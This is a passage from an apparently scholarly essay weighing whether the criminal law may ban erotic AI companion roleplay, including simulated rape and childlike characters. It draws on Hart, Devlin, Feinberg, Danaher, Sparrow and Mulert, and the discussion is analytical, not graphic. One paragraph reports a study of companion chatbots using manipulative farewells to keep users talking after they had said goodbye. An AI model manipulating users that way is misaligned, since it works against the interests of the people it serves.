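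Hart replied that what to punish and how severely to punish it are separate questions. Parliament can make theft a crime because it harms owners, and a judge can still give the more wicked thief a longer sentence. Hart seems right. Both men in Stephen's example have already committed a crime, so the example can't show that wickedness should be a crime when it harms nobody. Likewise, a judge may lengthen a sentence for assault because the attacker was cruel, but it doesn't follow that cruelty to a fictional character should be an offence.

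### The Wolfenden Report and Devlin's lecture

At the end of 1954, more than 1,000 men were in prison in England and Wales for homosexual acts. That year the government appointed a committee under John Wolfenden to review the law on homosexuality and prostitution. The committee reported in 1957 that the criminal law exists to preserve public order and decency, to protect people from what is offensive or injurious, and to guard the vulnerable against exploitation and corruption. Beyond those purposes, it said, there had to be a realm of private morality and immorality that was "not the law's business". It recommended, by twelve votes to one, legalising sex between consenting men in private, and added that legalising it did not mean approving of it.

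On the committee's principle, the law should leave cases 1 and 2 alone unless somebody corrupts or exploits the user. In *The Enforcement of Morals* (1959), a lecture to the British Academy, the High Court judge Patrick Devlin argued that this exception was far too wide. He pointed out that the committee wanted to keep punishing people who live off prostitutes' earnings, although it admitted that most prostitutes had chosen the work and that the arrangement generally suited both sides. The committee justified this on the ground that such people exploit the weaknesses of prostitute and customer. Devlin answered that all sexual immorality exploits human weakness, so the exception would let the law intervene everywhere.

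His point applies to AI companions. A legislator who says that an erotic companion "exploits" its users, only because a company makes money from their desires, may really be objecting to the sex. The manipulative farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments are different because they kept people talking after those people had said goodbye.

Devlin's own argument has four steps:

1. A society consists partly of shared ideas about how its members should live.
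2. It needs this shared morality in order to survive, just as it needs a government.
3. A society may use the law to protect whatever it needs in order to survive, which is why it punishes treason.
4. Any immoral act, even a private one, is capable of weakening the shared morality.

Devlin concluded that there can be no theoretical limit to the state's power to legislate against immorality. A man who gets drunk at home every night may hurt only himself, but Devlin asked what sort of society it would be if a quarter or a half of the population did the same. In the survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 27% of online American adults counted as companion users. That is already more than a quarter, though most of them are not doing anything that many people would call immoral.

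Devlin also appealed to the law on consent. A murderer cannot use his victim's consent as a defense, even if he is no danger to anyone else. Devlin thought the only explanation was that the law protects a moral principle, the sanctity of life, as well as individuals. Hart offered paternalism as another explanation.

### Devlin's limits on enforcement

Devlin refused to exempt private life from the law in principle, but he gave legislators several reasons to leave it alone in practice. He thought they should tolerate as much individual freedom as is consistent with the integrity of society, and respect privacy as far as possible. They should be slow to act on any new moral question, because public indignation may fade within a generation and the law is hard to change afterwards. They should also remember that the law sets minimum standards rather than ideals.

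Devlin proposed to find out what a society condemns by asking what twelve people chosen at random for a jury would agree on after discussion. He required both a real feeling of reprobation and a calm judgement that the practice injures society, and a majority's dislike was not nearly enough. He thought disgust was a good sign of reprobation if people felt it deeply and nobody had manufactured it.

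Devlin did not think that sex between men in private met his standard for punishment. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, he said he had favoured reform. He believed homosexuality was usually a miserable way of life, but that where there was no danger of corrupting the young, the law could do no good that outweighed the misery of exposure and prison. Punishment would not change anyone's desires, and he doubted that it deterred men, since the police caught them more or less by chance.

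### Hart's objections

Hart agreed that people can't live together without some shared morality, including rules against violence and dishonesty and some respect for promises and property. But the harm principle already supports laws that enforce those rules. To justify laws against private sexual conduct, Devlin needs the much stronger claim that a society is identical with its whole morality at a given moment. Hart objected that a society can survive a change in its morality, whereas this claim implies that Britain became a new country every time public opinion about divorce shifted.

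Devlin said history shows that a loosening of moral bonds is often the first stage of a society's disintegration, but he gave no examples. In a 1967 essay, Hart looked for a testable version of the claim. Thomas's *Social solidarity and the enforcement of morality revisited* describes how Hart turned to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, whose account he found relatively clear. Evidence might come from the history of collapsed societies, or from psychology, if people who gave up one moral rule also lost their restraint about others, such as the rule against violence. Also in 1967, Parliament legalised private sex between men over 21 in England and Wales, the reform that Devlin's lecture was about. Moral opinion there has changed enormously since then and society has not disintegrated, though one country can't refute a claim about what often happens.

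When Devlin published his lectures as a book in 1965, he replied that he had meant only that immorality, like subversion, is *capable* of threatening society, not that every departure from shared morality does. Legislators therefore can't put either beyond the law's reach in advance. This makes his argument more plausible but much less useful to anyone who wants a ban, because a legislator would still need evidence that erotic roleplay endangers something society depends on. Earlier generations were sure that heresy would destroy society, but Devlin himself accepted that religion had since become a private matter.

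C. L. Ten, in the Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis*, separates the claim that society will fall apart from what Hart called the "conservative thesis", that a majority may use the law to preserve its moral environment simply because it values it. The conservative thesis is harder to refute because it doesn't predict collapse. Its weakness is that it would also allow a majority to keep out a new religion or ban marriages between people of different races.

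The distinction between conventional and critical morality matters most when a society's shared morality is itself wrong. Hart noted that some societies condemned association between white and black people and punished it by law. Enforcing that morality was wrong even though their members shared it. If a society exists mainly to persecute a minority, it may be better that it disintegrate. Devlin had no good answer, because he thought the strength of people's belief mattered more than whether it was true.

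Hart also argued that any legal coercion needs a justification and that laws on sexual morality need an especially strong one, because they can cause "misery of a quite special degree". Most people who obey the law against theft do not have to resist a recurring desire to steal, but a law against a person's main sexual outlet affects them all the time, even if it is never enforced against them. For some adults in case 1, a companion may be that outlet.

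### Do people share a moral view of AI romance?

Devlin's argument depends on a shared morality for the law to defend. The Institute for Family Studies' *AI Lovers Are Coming, But We Don’t Have to Accept Them* reports the survey that comes closest to finding one. The institute and the polling firm YouGov found that 74% of young Americans were uncomfortable with AI romance or considered it unethical. Only 7% of Generation Z adults were open to having an AI partner, although 23% thought AI could replace real romantic relationships.

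The 74% combines two different answers. Someone may be uncomfortable with open-heart surgery, or with a friend's marriage to a much older man, without thinking that anyone has done wrong. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to Devlin in the 1960s, arguing that prejudice and personal aversion are not a moral position, however many people share them. A legislator should find out what reasons people have for a majority reaction before treating it as a moral conviction.

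Opposition also varied with income. Among young adults without a partner, 80% of those earning $100,000 or more opposed or were uncomfortable with AI boyfriends and girlfriends, compared with 64% of those earning less than $40,000. Yet lower-income respondents were more likely to see AI as a destructive force. The institute's explanation is that marriage has weakened most in poorer communities, which gives AI companies an opportunity. Whatever the cause, a ban on AI romance would enforce a view more common among the well-off and would probably restrict poorer people more.

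Other polls found even stronger aversion, but not moral condemnation. Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) reports that 92% of 1,000 American adults were unlikely to consider an AI partner, but people can be unwilling to do something without thinking it wrong. The Watchmen Daily Journal's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 10,000 people in six large economies. Almost half of young adults thought that AI romance would make people happier over the next decade by giving them emotional support, as did a quarter of people aged 55 and over.

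The clearest moral question in these polls concerns infidelity. Talker Research found that 24% of Americans, and 36% of Generation Z, think flirting with an AI counts as cheating. Vantage Point Counseling's *Artificial Romance* also found that people aged 60 and over were more likely to say an intimate relationship with an AI is not cheating, though the same firm's 28% figure for romantic use looks much too high. Young people may take these relationships more seriously, both as a comfort and as a betrayal. The objection to cheating is that it deceives or neglects a human partner, so it doesn't apply to a user in case 1 who is single. Devlin thought adultery could damage society as much as bigamy, but accepted that a law against it would be too difficult to enforce.

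By a rough calculation, these figures fall far short of the agreement Devlin's jury would need. Even on the generous assumption that 74% of all adults believed AI romance to be immoral, the chance that twelve people picked at random would all believe it before discussion is 0.74 to the twelfth power, or about 3%. For an even chance of a unanimous jury, about 94% of the public would have to agree. Discussion could bring jurors together, but it could also persuade some of them that they shouldn't judge a stranger's use of a chatbot.

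For case 1, these surveys show widespread distaste but little sign of a shared moral judgement. None of them covered case 2. Nearly everyone believes that rape is a grave wrong, but people who share that belief can disagree about whether it is wrong to act out a rape with a fictional character. Twelve jurors would probably argue about it at length. Devlin's advice to be slow on new moral questions seems sensible here, because most people have had only a few years to think about AI companions.

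### Moore and deserved punishment

In the 1960s, most criminal law theorists thought that Hart had clearly won the argument against Devlin. But Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, notes that when a journal marked the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book in 2013, well over half the contributors thought Devlin had the stronger argument. Most moralists today still reject Devlin's reliance on popular belief and appeal instead to what is really wrong.

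The American legal philosopher Michael Moore defends legal moralism in *Placing Blame* (1997). He starts from retributivism, the theory that the state should punish wrongdoers because they deserve it. On his account, anyone who culpably does something morally wrong deserves punishment, and the purpose of criminal law is to impose it. The state therefore has some reason to punish every culpable wrong, whether or not it harms anyone. The same theory rules out punishing what is not wrong. Moore thinks there is nothing wrong with homosexuality, so in his view the state never had any reason to punish it, and the question of tolerating it should not have come up.

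Applying Moore's theory to case 1 requires identifying something the user has done wrong. The user has not mistreated the chatbot if it has no interests, and a user who is single has not broken a promise to a partner. A moral theory that condemns all sex outside marriage would count the user's conduct as wrong, but it would give the state the same reason to punish masturbation and sex between unmarried couples. Some natural law philosophers, such as Robert George, do defend laws against sexual vice, but they appeal to human flourishing, not to what wrongdoers deserve.

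Case 2 is harder, because John Danaher and others have argued that simulating rape can be wrong even if it has no victim. If they are right, Moore's theory implies that the user deserves some punishment. It should be much less than a rapist deserves, since nobody has been raped. If the user deserves only a little punishment, that is a weak reason for a law.

Many people who believe in desert doubt that the state should deliver it. A man who lies to his brother out of spite may deserve to feel bad, but it doesn't follow that a court should make sure he does. Moore accepts that there is a reason to criminalise even treachery among friends, but he thinks the value of liberty and the costs of enforcement should stop the state from acting on it. He reaches the right answer, but arguably for the wrong reason, because most people would still say the matter was none of the state's business even if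 it could prosecute disloyal friends cheaply and accurately.

### Duff and the public's business

The philosopher Antony Duff tries to explain that reaction. In *The Realm of Criminal Law* (2018), he argues that an act's wrongness is a reason to criminalize it only if the act is a *public* wrong, meaning one for which people should have to answer to their fellow citizens. Whether a wrong is public doesn't depend on where it happens. Beating one's wife at home is a public wrong, although the law long treated it as a family matter, whereas breaking a promise to a friend in a crowded restaurant usually is not.

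On this view, case 1 is easy. If the user has a partner who considers the roleplay a betrayal, the user may owe an explanation to that partner, but not to the rest of the country. In case 2, anyone who wants a ban has to explain why a private fiction is the public's business, and showing that the roleplay is depraved isn't enough. They might argue that it expresses contempt for women as equal citizens, which is an argument from equality.

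The problem with Duff's test is that it depends on a prior view about what citizens owe each other. A devout community could say that private blasphemy concerns everyone, because its members have built their common life around worship. Moore and others object that Duff makes what counts as a crime depend too much on what a particular society happens to value. Duff denies this, but he still needs some way to criticise a society that treats too much as the public's business. A liberal would probably say that an act becomes the public's business when it violates somebody's rights, which brings back most of the harm principle.

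### Feinberg on harmless wrongdoing

In *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), the last volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, Feinberg granted the moralists that some things are evil although they harm nobody. He called these evils "free-floating" because no particular person has a grievance about them, and he argued that they do not justify punishment. When the state imprisons a burglar, it can point to the householders whose rights it is protecting, but a man imprisoned for a harmless wrong has lost his liberty for nobody's sake, which makes him the only person with a grievance.

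A retributivist would answer that justice requires the punishment even if it benefits no individual. This may be the deepest disagreement between the two sides. Moore thinks it is good in itself for wrongdoers to get what they deserve, whereas Feinberg thinks the state must be able to justify a prison sentence by what it does for other people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a subtler problem for Feinberg. His definition of harm requires a wrong, so wrongness is already central to his theory, and he needs to explain why it should stop mattering when there is no harm. The best reply is that two conditions can both be necessary without either counting for anything alone. A contract, for example, needs both an offer and an acceptance, but an unaccepted offer does not create even a partial contract.

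The hardest example for Feinberg was a gladiatorial contest in which willing fighters kill each other before a willing audience. Everyone has consented, so nobody is harmed in his sense, yet most people would want to ban it. He suggested that a crowd that enjoys watching men die may become dangerous to others, which is an argument from harm. He also described a more cautious liberalism, which concedes that a free-floating evil may be a reason for a criminal law but hardly ever a sufficient one.

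This example supports a ban in case 2 less than it might seem, because much of the horror comes from real men dying. If animated figures do the fighting and one person watches at home, the contest becomes a violent video game, which most people think adults should be free to play. Someone who finds case 2 worse than a violent game needs to explain why.

### Moralists who oppose a ban

A moralist can believe that case 2 is wrong and that wrongness is a reason for punishment, and still vote against a law against it. Suppose that 100,000 adults simulate rape with a chatbot each year and the police, relying on tip-offs, convict 20 of them. Even by Moore's standards, the law achieves very little justice, because only those 20 get what they deserve, while all 100,000 live with the threat of prosecution. To catch many more, the police would have to read private conversations on a huge scale.

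Officials could also abuse such a law by choosing to investigate a journalist or a political opponent, and criminals could use it to extort money. So many criminals did this with Britain's law against sex between men that people called it the "blackmailer's charter".

Moore raises another drawback of bans when he discusses prostitution, which he says continues even when the state forbids it. A ban restricts the trade to people who are willing to break the law, which raises prices and profits and attracts organised crime. The effect on prices should be weaker for AI companions, because software is cheap to copy and some people can run a model at home. But users who can't do that might turn to illegal sites, whose owners would have little reason to keep conversations secure or to refuse service to children. A moralist has to count these results against a ban too.

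Liberals don't have to approve of anything they would leave legal. Someone who accepts Feinberg's view can think case 2 is vile and refuse to work for a company that sells it.

So in practice, moralists and liberals may often vote the same way. They are most likely to disagree where enforcement is cheap and doesn't invade anyone's privacy. For example, if a law required companies to build a filter that blocks simulated rape but reports nobody and keeps no record, most of the practical objections would disappear, though adults would still lose the freedom to act out the scene. A liberal would oppose the law unless someone showed that the roleplay harms other people. A moralist would have to decide whether simulated rape is wrong, and whether it is wrong enough to outweigh the loss of freedom.

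## Simulated rape and child abuse: wrong without a victim?

Cases 2 and 3 are the most likely to give moralists an example of a harmless wrong. In case 2 an adult simulates a rape with an adult character, and case 3 involves a childlike character. Most of the philosophical work on such acts concerns robots, dolls and video games, so applying it to a conversation with a chatbot takes some care.

### Danaher's argument

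The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, considers sex robots that look and move like people and have some artificial intelligence. He assumes that they feel nothing. In his terms, a user simulates rape by having sex with a robot that clearly signals refusal. He begins with "purely robotic" acts, which make the user neither more nor less likely to attack a person, and argues as follows:

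1. The criminal law may properly regulate some conduct that is morally wrong, even if it harms nobody else.
2. Purely robotic rape and child sexual abuse are wrongs of this kind.
3. Therefore, the criminal law may properly regulate them.

He borrows the first premise from Duff's theory of public wrongs and from the philosopher Steven Wall instead of defending it himself. Wall argues that if the law may protect people's well-being, it may also protect their moral character, because nobody can live well without self-respect, which depends on decent habits and dispositions. But here the law would protect the user's own character, so this version of moralism faces the same objections as hard paternalism.

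Danaher calls his argument tentative and has a lot of sympathy for the liberal view it contradicts. In a blog post about the paper, *Should we criminalise robotic rape and robotic child sexual abuse?*, he says he is "not advocating criminalisation". When a reader objected to the first premise, Danaher replied that his argument might be a reductio of legal moralism, one that shows moralism to be false by drawing an unacceptable conclusion from it, and that this wouldn't bother him much.

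### What enjoyment reveals about character

To support the second premise, Danaher starts with a user who mistakes the robot for a real child. English law can punish people for attempting a crime that was impossible in the circumstances. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), for example, the courts upheld a man's conviction for an attempted drugs offence although his powder was harmless vegetable matter. Someone who believed a chatbot was a real child could similarly be guilty. In case 3, though, the user knows there is no child.

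For users who know what they are doing, he relies on the philosopher Stephanie Patridge. She argues that some images have an "incorrigible social meaning", which no morally sensitive person could reasonably deny. Examples include racist caricatures and *RapeLay*, a 2006 Japanese video game in which the player stalks and rapes a mother and her two daughters. On her view, anyone who enjoys the game probably either wants to do such things in reality or is insensitive to what they mean in a society where many women fear rape.

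Danaher thinks this applies even more strongly to robots, because the user acts with their own body rather than through a character on a screen. He cites an experiment in which people found it very hard to smash a fake baby's head on a table or hit someone's knee with a fake hammer, even though they knew it would do no damage. He infers that people who enjoy simulating rape either lack this resistance or have overcome it, and that both reflect badly on them.

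The inference is weaker than it looks. Medical students also overcome a strong resistance when they first cut into a corpse, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. Danaher himself cites a study in which more than 40% of men had fantasized about rape. The study is from 1980 and had only 92 participants, but if it is even roughly right, such fantasies are too common to be a reliable sign of bad character.

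The reader who objected to the first premise also suggested a third attitude. Some people may enjoy a simulation *because* it is unreal, while having no desire for the real act and understanding why others disapprove. Danaher found this interesting but was suspicious of anyone who claimed to like robots for being robots and still wanted one that simulated refusal. But people who enjoy horror films because the danger is unreal still want the films to depict danger.

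Another problem is that Wall's principle concerns conduct that makes a person's character worse, and a violent roleplay may only reveal a character that is already bad. If a man already feels contempt for women, the roleplay may express his contempt without adding to it, and a ban would leave his character the same. To apply the principle here, Danaher would need evidence that the practice changes people, but he wanted an argument that didn't depend on such evidence.

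Finally, Danaher's argument assumes that the user plays the attacker. He sets aside robots for people who fantasise about being raped, because he doesn't think they raise a question about criminalisation. But in violent scenarios on Character.AI, the user more often plays the victim, so his argument may not apply to much of the roleplay that case 2 covers.

### What a simulation represents

*Robots, rape, and representation* (Sparrow, 2017) focuses more on the people who design such machines. Sparrow argues that it is unethical to design a realistic female robot to refuse sex so that users can enjoy raping it. He suspects that such robots would lead to more rapes because they associate rape with pleasure, much as advertisements associate soft drinks with pleasure, but he accepts that many people will not be persuaded. He also objects that the robot expresses disrespect for women and that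 enjoying the simulated rape is a vice.

The objection from disrespect depends on what the act represents. According to Sparrow, that depends on what other members of the community would understand if they saw or heard about the act. The user can't decide it for himself, just as a speaker can't give an English word a new meaning by private decision. On this view, if the robot is shaped like a woman and cries out that the man is raping it, the act represents the rape of a woman, even if he sincerely desires the robot as a robot.

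His objection about vice comes from virtue ethics, which judges people by their settled dispositions, including what they take pleasure in. He thinks someone who regularly enjoys simulating rape is sexist and cruel even if they never hurt anybody. He admits that patting a robot dog does not make anyone kind, so it is not obvious why mistreating a robot should make anyone cruel. He suggests that virtue may depend more on action than vice does, but leaves the question open.

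Sparrow also argues that designers face a dilemma. If a female robot can refuse sex, some users will rape it. If it always consents, it represents women as always available, a belief that encourages rape. He concludes that there may be no ethical way to build a sex robot modelled on a woman, though one that looked like a machine might avoid the problem. The objection to a robot that always consents also applies to case 1, since most users of an erotic companion presumably expect it to agree.

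A chatbot companion can refuse sex and then stop writing the scene, whereas a user can still use a robot's body after it refuses. A company could therefore build a chatbot that sometimes declines sex without allowing anyone to simulate raping it.

Danaher later became less confident in arguments from symbolism, including his own. In *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate* (2017), he argues that designers can change what sex robots represent, and that societies can change what a practice means. Herodotus describes the Greeks burning their dead to honour them, and another people eating theirs for the same reason. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea also ate their dead out of respect, but caught a brain disease by doing so, which gave them a strong reason to show respect differently. Danaher concludes that we should judge such practices by their consequences. If simulation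 turned out to prevent assaults, we would have reason to revise our view of what it means.

An act's meaning could change, but that doesn't excuse somebody who does it while it is still insulting. A racial slur is an insult today even if it becomes harmless in a century. But a slur usually insults somebody who hears it or hears about it. In case 2, only the user reads the conversation, so any contempt in it is much closer to a contemptuous thought than to a public insult.

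### The gamer's dilemma

Millions of people kill characters in video games without thinking it wrong, but most of them would be appalled by a game in which the player sexually abused a child. In 2009 the philosopher Morgan Luck asked what the moral difference is, since neither game has a victim. If there is none, either both acts are permissible or neither is. He called this the gamer's dilemma.

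In *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma*, Montefiore and Formosa (2022) break the dilemma into three claims. Gamers are justified in thinking that virtual murder is permissible, they are justified in thinking that virtual child abuse is not, and they cannot point to a relevant moral difference. Some philosophers try to *resolve* the dilemma by finding such a difference, while others try to *dissolve* it by rejecting one of the two judgements. The same problem arises with AI companions, because people who condemn case 3 may see nothing wrong with a murder mystery in which the user plays the killer.

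One possible difference is that virtual abuse encourages real abuse more than virtual murder encourages real murder, but Montefiore and Formosa found too little research to tell. Christopher Bartel proposed that virtual child abuse is wrong because it is child pornography. His critics answered that pornography made with real children is wrong largely because it involves abusing them, and that no one abuses a child to make a virtual scene.

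Neil Levy argued that virtual child pornography makes inequality erotic and so sets back women's efforts to achieve sexual equality. Patridge objected that even if this is true, it can't be what disturbs people about the game, because their reaction surely has something to do with children. Montefiore and Formosa replied that society sexualises children too, so the same complaint can be made on their behalf.

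They also mention a difference that seems more promising. To play a game of virtual child abuse as its designer intends, the player has to find it erotic, whereas in most games with killing, the player only has to want to win. The player's arousal at child abuse is real even though the abuse is simulated. This would explain why people also dislike a game whose only attraction is the pleasure of torturing someone. It also makes case 3 look worse than an ordinary murder mystery, because of what the user enjoys rather than any effect on a victim.

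Other philosophers try to dissolve the dilemma. Some say that games lie inside a "magic circle" where ordinary morality doesn't apply, so both acts are permissible. John Tillson holds that simulating any serious wrong is itself wrong to some degree. Rami Ali thinks that both acts can be permissible in a game that tells a fixed story, because the player has little choice, but that both can be wrong in a simulation, where the player freely chooses what to do. Luck accepted some of this but argued that the dilemma remains in many games, such as competitive shooting games. On Ali's view, a companion would be closer to a simulation, because the user can take the scene almost anywhere.

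Montefiore and Formosa conclude that the dilemma applies only to a narrower range of cases, and that the remaining difference may not be moral. Virtual child abuse might be in terrible taste, break the conventions of storytelling, or be "suberogatory" (bad to do but not wrong). If they are right, a legal moralist cannot rely on the second premise in those cases.

*The Robo-Barbie Dilemma* (Luck, Montefiore and Bartel, 2025) extends the discussion to what it calls artificial moral patients, which are things people make to resemble beings that can be wronged, although they can't be wronged themselves. Its examples include ChatGPT, sex dolls, social robots and video game characters. The paper asks whether work on the gamer's dilemma can help decide how people should treat all of them. One complication is that a companion usually has no score or plot that requires a killing, so its user can't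 claim, as a gamer can, to be acting only to win.

### Rape play between people

Some couples act out rape by agreement, a practice known as consensual non-consent. In one American survey of 1,440 students, 10% had done so. Another reader of Danaher's blog asked why this should be legal for couples but not for someone alone with a machine. In 2025, Britain, Canada and Australia banned *No Mercy*, a video game about rape and incest. Its developers defended it with the same comparison.

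Mulert (2026), in *Contextual negation by moral opposition*, tries to explain the difference. The argument has six steps:

1. Simulating a wrong is itself a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. This is Tillson's view, and his reason is that the simulation disrespects the people who suffer the real thing.
2. Simulated rape is therefore a pro tanto wrong whether the partner is a person or a machine.
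3. Couples who follow good practice discuss their limits beforehand, agree on a safe word that stops the scene at once, and look after each other afterwards.
4. These arrangements affirm each partner's sexual autonomy, the very value that rape violates, and so cancel the wrong of simulating it.
5. A person alone with a machine has nobody else's autonomy to respect, so nothing cancels the wrong.
6. Rape play between people is therefore sometimes permissible, but using a robot designed to simulate rape never is.

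The fourth step has limits. Mulert imagines a couple who follow all these rules, but the woman plays a real, named rape victim in their scenes. The couple's consent does not affirm that victim's autonomy, so the wrong remains. The same objection would apply if the user in case 4 simulated raping the former partner.

Mulert acknowledges that it is odd for a simulated assault to be worse when the partner is a machine that cannot suffer. The premises also don't establish the conclusion that using the machine is never permissible. Even if nothing *cancels* the pro tanto wrong of using it, Mulert would still have to show that nothing ever outweighs that wrong.

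Tillson's premise is also very broad. If simulating a murder disrespects murder victims, then everyone who plays a shooting game does some wrong. Hardly anyone believes this wrong is serious, and if it is slight, the premise can't fully explain what is bad about simulated rape. The history of violence against women might supply the rest of the explanation, but then the argument depends on equality between the sexes, not on simulation itself.

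The philosopher Garry Young proposes a different test, based on whether someone enjoys the fiction itself or uses it as a substitute for what they really want. He thinks motive alone gives no reason to treat roleplay, video games and robots differently. Mulert replies that a simulation can be disrespectful whatever the motive.

### Safe words, novels and survivors

A companion could discuss limits before a scene, stop when the user types a safe word, and ask afterwards how the user feels. Mulert says a robot like this only simulates respect. One objection is that if a simulated rape can express real disrespect, a simulated negotiation should be able to express real respect. Mulert answers that disrespect can be one-sided, but respect requires recognising someone. A person who burns a pride flag alone in their room disrespects gay people, but a person who raises one there does not respect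 them in the same full sense.

But people do show respect when they are alone. Someone who tends a stranger's grave respects the dead person, who will never know about it. If a private simulation can disrespect women who are absent, careful conduct within it could presumably show them some respect too. When the user plays the victim, the safe word also gives the only human involved a way to stop.

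Mulert's argument concerns people who simulate sexual violence, so it doesn't condemn those who read about it in novels or watch depictions of it. Danaher similarly notes that readers take no part in creating a story, whereas players recreate a game's scene each time they play. A companion's user writes about half of the text, and so resembles a novelist more than a reader.

Like the companion's user, a novelist who writes a rape scene from the attacker's point of view works alone and has no partner whose consent could cancel the wrong. If writing counts as simulating, Mulert's argument condemns the novelist too, and if it doesn't, the argument may not apply to text roleplay. A defender could say that a serious novel helps readers understand rape while the roleplay only arouses the user. But then the wrong depends on the purpose rather than on the presence of another person, and plenty of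 erotic fiction also has no purpose except to arouse. Sparrow shares the general worry, and writes that art and literature would be "very fraught activities" if every desire they evoked had to pass a moral test.

Survivors of rape are the hardest case for Mulert's fifth step. In one experimental therapy, a therapist speaks through a deepfake of the attacker so that the patient can confront him. Mulert thinks this simulation may not be wrong, because the therapy is meant to restore the survivor's sense of control. Suppose instead that a survivor replays the assault alone with a chatbot and this time stops it. On a strict reading of the argument, the survivor acts wrongly because no therapist or partner is involved.

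That can't be right. The autonomy that matters most is the survivor's own, and the survivor is present and in charge of the scene. Mulert doubts that negotiating with oneself could show respect for *another* person's autonomy, but in this case it doesn't have to. The roleplay might still be distressing, which would be a good reason to suggest doing it with a therapist, but it isn't an insult to survivors.

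### Childlike dolls and robots

Case 3 has a closer parallel in the debate about sex dolls and robots that look like children. In 2017 British prosecutors began using an 1876 customs law, which bans importing "indecent or obscene" articles, against people who had ordered such dolls from abroad. The following year the US House of Representatives passed a bill to ban their import and sale.

In *Child sex dolls and robots*, Chatterjee defends a harm-based approach to the law in England. Chatterjee would make it a crime to produce, distribute or possess a doll based on a real child, for example one made using photographs or a body scan. A ban is harder to justify for dolls that are not based on a real child. Their circulation might make abuse seem normal, and Chatterjee thinks this "cultural harm" could justify restricting distribution, but would exempt people who make one only for their own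 private use. Canada's Supreme Court reached a similar position on private writing and drawings in *Sharpe*.

The early prosecutions did not follow this reasoning. In one 2017 case, the court sentenced a man to two years in prison for importing a doll and eight months for making and possessing indecent images of children. On a harm-based view, the images would normally bring the longer sentence, since such images usually record the abuse of real children.

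Prosecutors also argued that a doll can be a sign of other offences. Border officials had intercepted 123 dolls in just over a year, and of the seven people charged with importing them, six also faced allegations connected with child pornography. But we can infer little about the other buyers from these cases, because the authorities may have been more likely to charge people who also had illegal images. And even if a doll helps the police decide whom to watch, that is not in itself a reason to ban dolls, just as it is not for violent pornography.

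The moralist case does not depend on showing that simulated abuse leads to other crimes. Danaher (2019) argues in *Regulating Child Sex Robots* that using a childlike sex robot shows a serious defect of character. He draws on Litska Strikwerda, who thinks that the best kind of sex is mutual and consensual. In her view, masturbation falls short of this ideal but doesn't endorse anything bad. Sex with a childlike robot imitates an act to which a child can never consent, so she thinks it endorses that act and erodes respect for persons.

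Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Braanen Sterri disagree. They argue that people don't choose to be sexually attracted to children, and that someone who uses a substitute so as never to harm a child may be showing concern for children. Danaher replies that this describes only some of the likely users, and that whether using the substitute shows good character depends on whether it leads people away from children or towards them. He adds that a lesser evil is not a good, since beating someone up is better than killing them but is still wrong. This comparison assumes what it is meant to prove, because a beating, unlike the use of a robot, has a victim.

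Danaher accepts that if childlike robots reduced child abuse, this would outweigh the moral objection, though he would still allow them only in licensed facilities and with selected therapists. He doubts that they would. The Dunkelfeld Project, a large German programme for people attracted to children, uses therapy and medication to help them control their desires, and does not offer an outlet. Research on anger also counts against a safe outlet. In one experiment, people who hit a punching bag while thinking of someone who had angered them were more likely to punish that person afterwards. Sexual desire may not work like anger, but he thinks a proper trial would be expensive and unlikely to give a clear answer. He therefore favours restriction, perhaps with heavy fines instead of prison.

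For case 3, the two approaches lead to different laws. The character copies no real child, and the user keeps the text private. Chatterjee's reasoning would therefore protect a user who creates the character, but could still allow restrictions on a company that offers it to the public. Danaher's argument from moral character applies to both the user and the company, though he thinks the company's vice may be less serious. His case for restriction also relies on uncertainty about harm, so good evidence that the roleplay was harmless would weaken it.

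### Text, voice and bodily form

Danaher thinks his argument becomes more persuasive as a robot becomes more human in appearance, movement and intelligence. A text companion has no body, but it converses far better than any robot he could have examined in 2014. It is therefore unclear whether his argument is stronger or weaker for text companions than for the robots he had in mind.

The claim about character relies on the user of a robot physically performing the act. In a text roleplay, the user only types, and often writes as an invented character. The experiment with the fake hammer involved physical movements, so it doesn't show that people feel a similar resistance to typing a sentence. A voice that sobs and pleads is harder to treat as just a story, and someone who can listen to it with pleasure may have overcome more of their ordinary sympathy. So the evidence about the user's character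 seems weakest for text, stronger for voice and strongest for a robot.

The claim about disrespect does not weaken in the same way, because a sentence can represent rape at least as clearly as a doll can. But novels can represent rape too, so anyone who wants to ban text roleplay for what its words represent has to explain why novels should remain legal. They can't avoid this problem by objecting to the physical rehearsal of an assault instead, because text roleplay doesn't involve any.

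### From wrong to forbidden

Case 3 is a more plausible example of a harmless wrong than case 2. It seems bad to take sexual pleasure in the idea of abusing a child, even if nobody suffers for it. Case 2 is too varied for a single verdict, because it includes a man who enjoys feeling contempt for women, a woman who fantasises about being overpowered, and a survivor who wants the scene to end differently.

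This variety is a problem for the law. Danaher says the law should look at whether a type of act is generally wrong and deal with excuses case by case. But in his argument, the wrong lies mostly in the user's attitude, which a transcript may not show. A court would have to ask why the defendant enjoyed the scene. Criminal courts often decide what someone intended, but they are poorly equipped to judge what a fantasy meant to the person who had it.

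Danaher also argues that uncertainty about real-world effects may strengthen the case for banning robots that simulate rape. He draws on the legal philosopher Leslie Green, who thinks the law can improve a society's attitudes to consent. Danaher suggests that if those attitudes are already bad, the law should not risk making them worse. But the same reasoning would allow a ban on any book or film that might encourage bad attitudes, and its author could never prove that it doesn't. Mill required a definite risk of damage, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the ban.

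Danaher suggests enforcing restrictions against manufacturers, or giving users fines or therapy instead of prison, which answers much of the worry about excessive punishment. He is less convincing on privacy. He says that mass surveillance is already common and that people may care less about privacy than they used to. Even if that is true, losing some privacy is no reason to give up more, and few people would want the police to read their sexual fantasies.

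Motives would be less of a problem for a law against case 3, because the childlike character appears in the transcript whatever the user was thinking. But an adult who writes with a chatbot about being abused as a child may produce a transcript that is hard to distinguish with a filter.

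## Human flourishing and marriage as grounds

Most people would think that watching television alone every evening for forty years, without much enjoying it, is a poor way to live, even if there is nothing wrong in doing so. Perfectionists think such judgements can be true whatever the person living the life believes, and that the state may act on them.

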